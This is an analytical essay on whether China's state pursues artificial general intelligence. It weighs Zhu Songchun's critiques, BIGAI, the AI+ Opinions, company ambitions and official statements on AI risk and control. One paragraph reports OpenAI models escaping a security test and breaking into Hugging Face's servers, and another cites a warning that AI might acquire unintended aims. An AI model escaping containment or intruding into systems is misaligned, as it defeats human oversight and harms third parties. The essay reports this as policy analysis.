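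The claim about mathematics has turned out to be wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier that month a startup's research system, using another Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About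 Quantum Speedups* (2026).

These systems are more than next-word predictors, since developers give them further training and tools such as Lean, and Hannas and colleagues allowed that add-ons might repair some faults. But Lean only checks a proof, which the system still has to find, and the improvements did not require a body or a copy of the brain. The complaint about hallucination holds up better, because most questions outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean to catch a false step.

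Zhu had given a general reply four months before the Riemann proof, in a speech at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In the published text, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), Zhu argues that intelligence comes from within, and that an intelligent agent explores and creates because its values drive it to, whereas a language model passively fits outside data. Zhu blames the boom on a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, and treats that summer's turmoil in technology shares as confirmation. Falling share prices may show that investors paid too much, but they are weak evidence of what the technology can do.

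In the Tencent Technology interview, Zhu conceded that language models had improved at conversation and using tools, and said they could be valuable without being AGI. But he compared scaling them up to giving someone stacks of exam papers in advance and expecting them to develop general ability. This comparison fits the Riemann proof badly, because nobody already had a solution to that problem.

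Zhu's remaining objections concern bodies, goals and values. The first is largely empirical, and BIGAI has the means to test it. *TongSIM* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulator of the same name, in which researchers used prompts alone, without retraining, to make ordinary multimodal models act as household agents. The agents' jobs included setting tables, tidying rooms and packing luggage. At each step a model received camera images and a written list of objects with their colours and positions, so it had much less to work out from the images. Even so, experiments like this give measurable results that bear on the objection about bodies, and better models could overturn it.

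Zhu's objection about goals concerns where a system's goals come from, not what it can do, so no theorem could answer it. A language-model agent with a broad assignment can choose its own intermediate steps, but a person usually supplies the assignment, and for Zhu that is enough to disqualify the agent. No theorem could answer his demand that a system's own values drive it, either. Neither requirement is obviously necessary under the January 2025 study's definition of general AI, which is AI that equals people in most mental skills. Part of Zhu's claim that language models cannot reach general AI is therefore true by his definition.

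In July Zhu named social intelligence, such as reading intentions and unspoken meanings, as the final barrier, and said that every current model fails completely at it. That is too strong. Hannas and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 paper by Street and colleagues in which, according to its title, language models match adult human performance on tests of reasoning about other minds. They also cite a 2023 paper by Ullman in which trivial changes to such tests caused models to fail.

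### Would built-in values suit the Party?

Hannas and colleagues argue that language models worry China's rulers because nobody can fully inspect or predict them, so censors must correct bad answers after the fact. Zhu proposes to build values into the system from the start, so that they guide what it learns as well as what it says. Hannas and colleagues reason that if officials choose those values, China could have general AI that stays within the Party's bounds and reinforces state ideology, "potentially forever". Their later study of Wuhan describes AI there as already imbued with the Party's values. Johnson similarly expects that success would tie general AI to Party-state governance.

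Some of this is plausible. Zhu says that large models must understand human values before anyone can safely use them in areas important to the economy and people's livelihoods. A system that shows its reasoning, as BIGAI says Tongtong does, would also be easier to supervise. But in the passages that the January 2025 study quotes, Zhu speaks of human values and of trust between people. The analysts added the "socialist Party values." That may be a sensible guess about what a Chinese state institute would have to build, but it isn't a statement of BIGAI's design.

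Zhu's theory is also in tension with political control, because an AI that finds its own tasks and acts on its own values may be harder to control than one that acts only on instructions. Officials would have to trust that they had specified the values correctly and that the system would apply them as intended in unforeseen situations. A government preoccupied with control might well prefer a chatbot that follows instructions and has an effective filter.

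BIGAI's views can't be treated as the state's either. The state supports the institute with public money and a national laboratory, and the five-year plan leaves room for its approach, since, as Concordia AI notes, the plan doesn't bet solely on scaling. But in July 2026 Zhu, the institute's director, complained that Chinese science had long been stuck on questions defined by America, and that original research needing five or ten years struggled to find support. His complaints suggest that his views are not settled state policy. The city of Beijing helped to found BIGAI, but that same month its officials endorsed Tang Jie's drive to make foundation models as capable as possible, an approach that Zhu considers a dead end.

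## The case that Beijing wants adoption first, and the evidence that it wants limits

Zhu's complaint that long-term research struggles to find support is what sceptics of a Chinese AGI push would expect to hear. They think the national leadership sees AI mainly as something for factories, hospitals and government offices to use. The fullest version of their case comes from Kyle Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*

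Chan notes that American and Chinese officials largely agree on what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, but only the Americans talk about a race to AGI. Chan thinks this is partly because many people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI, and partly because few assume that whoever gets there first will win permanently. Chinese officials also treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. The AI+ initiative resembles the "Internet+" campaign of 2015, which aimed to get every industry online.

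Some of Chan's evidence about attitudes comes from company scientists. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, told a summit at Tsinghua University that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once someone has proved it. That view is reassuring for a company that is behind, and it is weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

Chan's list of actions is more useful. A government sprinting towards AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could, take over private data centres to pool their computing power, and stop companies from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these things. The chip evidence still held in November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for H200s from China, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent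 says* (2026). But these actions test only for a sprint. A government that expected general AI to take 20 years might well accept worse chips for a while to have its own.

The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's debate compares Chinese and American spending. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, intended to spend. The bank's money also has to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and low-flying aircraft. The Believer blames American export controls for the lack of giant Chinese computing clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small, often underused sites, because no investor believed in AGI enough to concentrate them.

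Rinehart's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) relies on an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI, which state television summed up with a headline about an "application-oriented approach". Johnson uses the same session to argue the opposite, quoting Xi Jinping's calls to advance basic theory and "win the advantage". Xi asked for both, so the session doesn't settle the dispute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue more carefully in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) that most influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that the leadership has not made AGI a national priority or target.

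All four pieces appeared before the March 2026 five-year plan, which includes a clause on exploring paths to general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could fairly reply that exploring general AI doesn't make it a target. Chan's argument is harder to defend because it relies on how rarely national documents mention the term.

The 2023 *People's Daily* article that followed the Politburo's statement on general AI is ambiguous, although Chan and ChinaTalk's Skeptic both cite it as clarifying that officials meant "general-purpose AI". In the passage Chan translates, the newspaper describes general AI as "also known as strong AI", a term that commonly means human-level AI, and as able to draw inferences as people do. But its examples are modest (combining text, images and speech, or applying past experience to a new task).

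### What the AI+ Opinions ask for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI+ Opinions, is stronger evidence for the sceptics. The State Council wants new-generation smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home appliances and wearables. The goal for 2035 is a "smart society", with no numerical target.

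The State Council doesn't say what the 70% is a percentage of. It could be people, companies or devices sold. Local officials have adopted the target anyway. Chongqing's municipal government promised in its AI+ plan of December 2025 to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80% by 2027.

Neither the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) nor the adjective 通用 ("general") by itself appears in the State Council's Chinese text. The drafters almost certainly knew the term, since the Politburo had used it two years earlier.

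Johnson nevertheless claims that the Opinions wrote "AGI-linked targets" into national planning. The only numerical targets are the two adoption rates, which Johnson connects to AGI by treating agents and smart devices as "applied AGI". Under that definition, selling more smart watches would count as progress towards AGI. Johnson also changes the meaning of one passage by adding the word "general". Johnson writes that the State Council wants companies with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase is 基于人工智能, "based on AI".

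Johnson could have made a better case from passages that the brief doesn't quote. In item 7, the State Council supports exploring several technical paths and new model architectures. In item 9 it wants faster progress on ultra-large computing clusters, and in item 13 it promises "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait. Item 12, on training and rewarding talent, encourages people to explore AI's "uncharted territories" (无人区), a phrase Xi used in a 2018 speech that Johnson treats as an early sign of AGI ambitions. A government that cared only about getting existing products into use would have little need for new architectures. But no official has a numerical target for exploring uncharted territories, as officials in Chongqing do for agents and devices.

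### Adoption as a route to general AI

Hannas, Chang and their colleagues think China is pursuing adoption and AGI together, and would say that the sceptics are wrong to treat them as alternatives. Their Wuhan study explains how adoption might contribute to AGI. According to CSET, exposing AI to real-world challenges supports "China’s march to general AI". For instance, a factory robot meets situations that its designers didn't foresee, and engineers can train the next version on its failures.

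Some Party writers share this view of how AI improves. Writing in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), a set of essays in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei argues that AI must leave the laboratory and learn in real settings. Yang says China's many industries let it become "smarter with use" (越用越聪明). But Yang also writes that people really want a technical system that extends human abilities, rather than a second kind of mind independent of humans, and that AI's final role is as a tool of production. Yang therefore agrees with Hannas and Chang about how AI improves, but shares the sceptics' view of the goal. The journal's editors offered the essays for readers' reference, so they aren't a statement of policy.

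The two-track theory is hard to disprove, because if every deployment counts as a step towards general AI, no adoption policy can count against it. A better test is what officials do when the two aims compete for scarce resources such as advanced chips, which can either train new models or run existing ones for customers. The nearest known example is Beijing city's apparent plan in 2023 to give teams building large models priority access to its pooled computing power. That favoured development over use, but it was one city's measure and concerned language models.

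Chip scarcity also complicates the sceptics' case that Beijing wants adoption first. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, lists Chinese developers' priorities as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan attributes these priorities to "industry constraints" as well as policy. If a shortage of chips explains much of this, the adoption-first policy is partly a response to scarcity and might not last if Chinese chips became plentiful.

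### Company aims and state direction

Chinese companies are much more open about wanting AGI than Chinese officials are. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin told interviewers that his company's name refers to the same goal. Chan quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicting in September 2025 that AI will go beyond AGI to superintelligence, which surpasses people and can improve itself. But ChinaTalk quotes Baidu's Robin Li saying that today's best AI is "far from AGI".

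Some of these companies have since made self-improvement a stated aim. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) "a very plain idea". The author's impression is that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu's speech is a clear exception.

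Johnson takes Wu's speech and the success of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs of what the "Party-state now views" as attainable and necessary. This is a large inference, because Wu runs a company that sells cloud computing and would have enough commercial reason to pursue AGI without any instruction from the Party. Wu has explained the company's interest by arguing that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry.

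Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, but the meetings don't show that Beijing is pushing for general AI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that hardware companies got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the Government Work Report Liang supposedly discussed with Li promoted AI+ and AI-enabled phones.

Zhipu is the hardest company to separate from the state. State-led funds invested in it in March 2025, and Beijing city officials endorsed Tang Jie's plans for its models in July 2026, so official support for the company goes beyond tolerance. But Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, says exploring AGI was the company's original purpose, which suggests that the city is backing an ambition the company already had.

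Chan argues that if Beijing were hiding an AGI programme, it would stop executives from talking about AGI so freely. That seems right. Their freedom to talk also suggests that the leadership has no strong objection to their goal, since it has silenced technology executives before.

### What the limits would restrict

A government can limit what AI systems say, what people use them for, who can obtain them, or how capable they may become. Only a limit on capability would directly stop anyone from building general AI. So far, Chinese measures and statements almost entirely concern the other three.

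The binding rules apply to content and to release within China. Baidu showed a demo of its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, but according to ChinaTalk it could not open the chatbot to the public until regulators finished their rules and granted a licence months later. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that Chinese companies also censor politically sensitive topics in the models they publish. Baidu's wait shows that Beijing will accept delay for the sake of control, but the company could keep improving its model in the meantime.

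At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for laws, rules on use and ethical codes, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Neither Rinehart nor Johnson quotes this part. Four months later the State Council included the monitoring and response systems in the AI+ Opinions, alongside warnings about hallucination, algorithmic bias and models whose workings nobody can inspect. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan repeated the call for laws, rules on use and ethical codes. These measures mainly restrict use, and some are still voluntary. In May 2026 Gizmodo described China's AI risk frameworks as optional.

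Xi's wording became stronger in July 2026. In a speech at the World AI Conference, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he said China must ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Taken literally, his words would forbid building a system that people could not control, which is a limit on capability. But Xi set no threshold at which work must stop, and in the quoted passage he did not say who would have the power to stop it.

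About a week later, Zhong Yan (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* that shows how a Party writer might apply this. It responded to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong wants to restrict use and release, with clear limits on what agents may decide and do, and safe deployment of frontier models. But Zhong explicitly rejects refusing to develop AI and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation.

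*Qiushi* published a starker warning on 16 November 2026. According to jacquesthibs, the journal said that an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) might give AI aims that people never intended and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, said that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The article didn't call for slowing down, so it restricts nothing. But it does weaken the sceptical argument that Chinese officials see AI as just another technology like electricity, because it warns of a danger that electricity doesn't pose.

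Zeng Yi, a prominent researcher of brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, does want a slower pace. In a dialogue published by *People's Daily* (2026), he said it was better to slow down slightly and secure the foundations of safety than to rush. He also called for an international body with the power to enforce rules. His remarks come closest to a call for limits on capability, and a commentator from the Party's main newspaper conducted the interview. But Zeng speaks as a scientist, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own.

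China's security officials seem to worry that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power at home. Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, reportedly warned in September 2026 that the risk could be immediate (The News International, *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact*, 2026). That fear will likely lead to tighter control of content and use. It might also make leaders wary of an AI that sets its own goals, as Zhu's would.

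Talks with the United States have so far produced a limit on one use of AI, in military decisions. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026) reports that Donald Trump spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails" after meeting Xi in May 2026. In September the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would do "some joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. These descriptions come from the American side, and China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Even if both armies keep the promise, it covers only who gives the order to attack and does not restrict what AI either country can build.

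The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a broader bargain neither realistic nor desirable, and recommends narrow talks on extreme risks, especially misuse that neither government can contain alone. It notes that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for such risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. Regulators would need tests like these to enforce any limit on capability.

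The last item supports the opposite view. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The restrictions would limit release only to foreigners, and they are close to what Chan said would signal a race, a move away from open models to protect a strategic advantage. No restrictions had followed by the World AI Conference later that month. Lab leaders there said the government had not pressured them to close their models, and Xi again praised open source, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

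### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about what counts as pursuing general AI. ChinaTalk asks whether officials believe that AI will surpass people across nearly all cognitive work within years, and are investing on that basis. Hannas and Chang ask whether the state endorses general AI and pays for research that might lead to it. A government that funds several routes at modest cost and expects results in 2045 would be pursuing general AI by Hannas and Chang's standard but not by ChinaTalk's.

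Johnson and ChinaTalk also differ on whose aims count as the state's. Johnson treats ministries, cities, laboratories and companies as parts of one system, and so counts a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as evidence about the Party. ChinaTalk describes a patchwork in which founders hope to build AGI while policymakers want practical results. The patchwork view fits Alibaba and DeepSeek better, but it fits Zhipu less well and the state-backed BIGAI hardly at all.

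Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite China's safety measures and its lack of an AGI race as two reasons for America to cooperate. Whether China has safety measures and whether it is racing toward AGI are separate questions. Hannas and colleagues argue that officials may be drawn to other kinds of general AI because they want control, in which case limits on content and use would be consistent with pursuing it. Only a limit on capability would conflict with that pursuit, and no Chinese leader has publicly proposed one.
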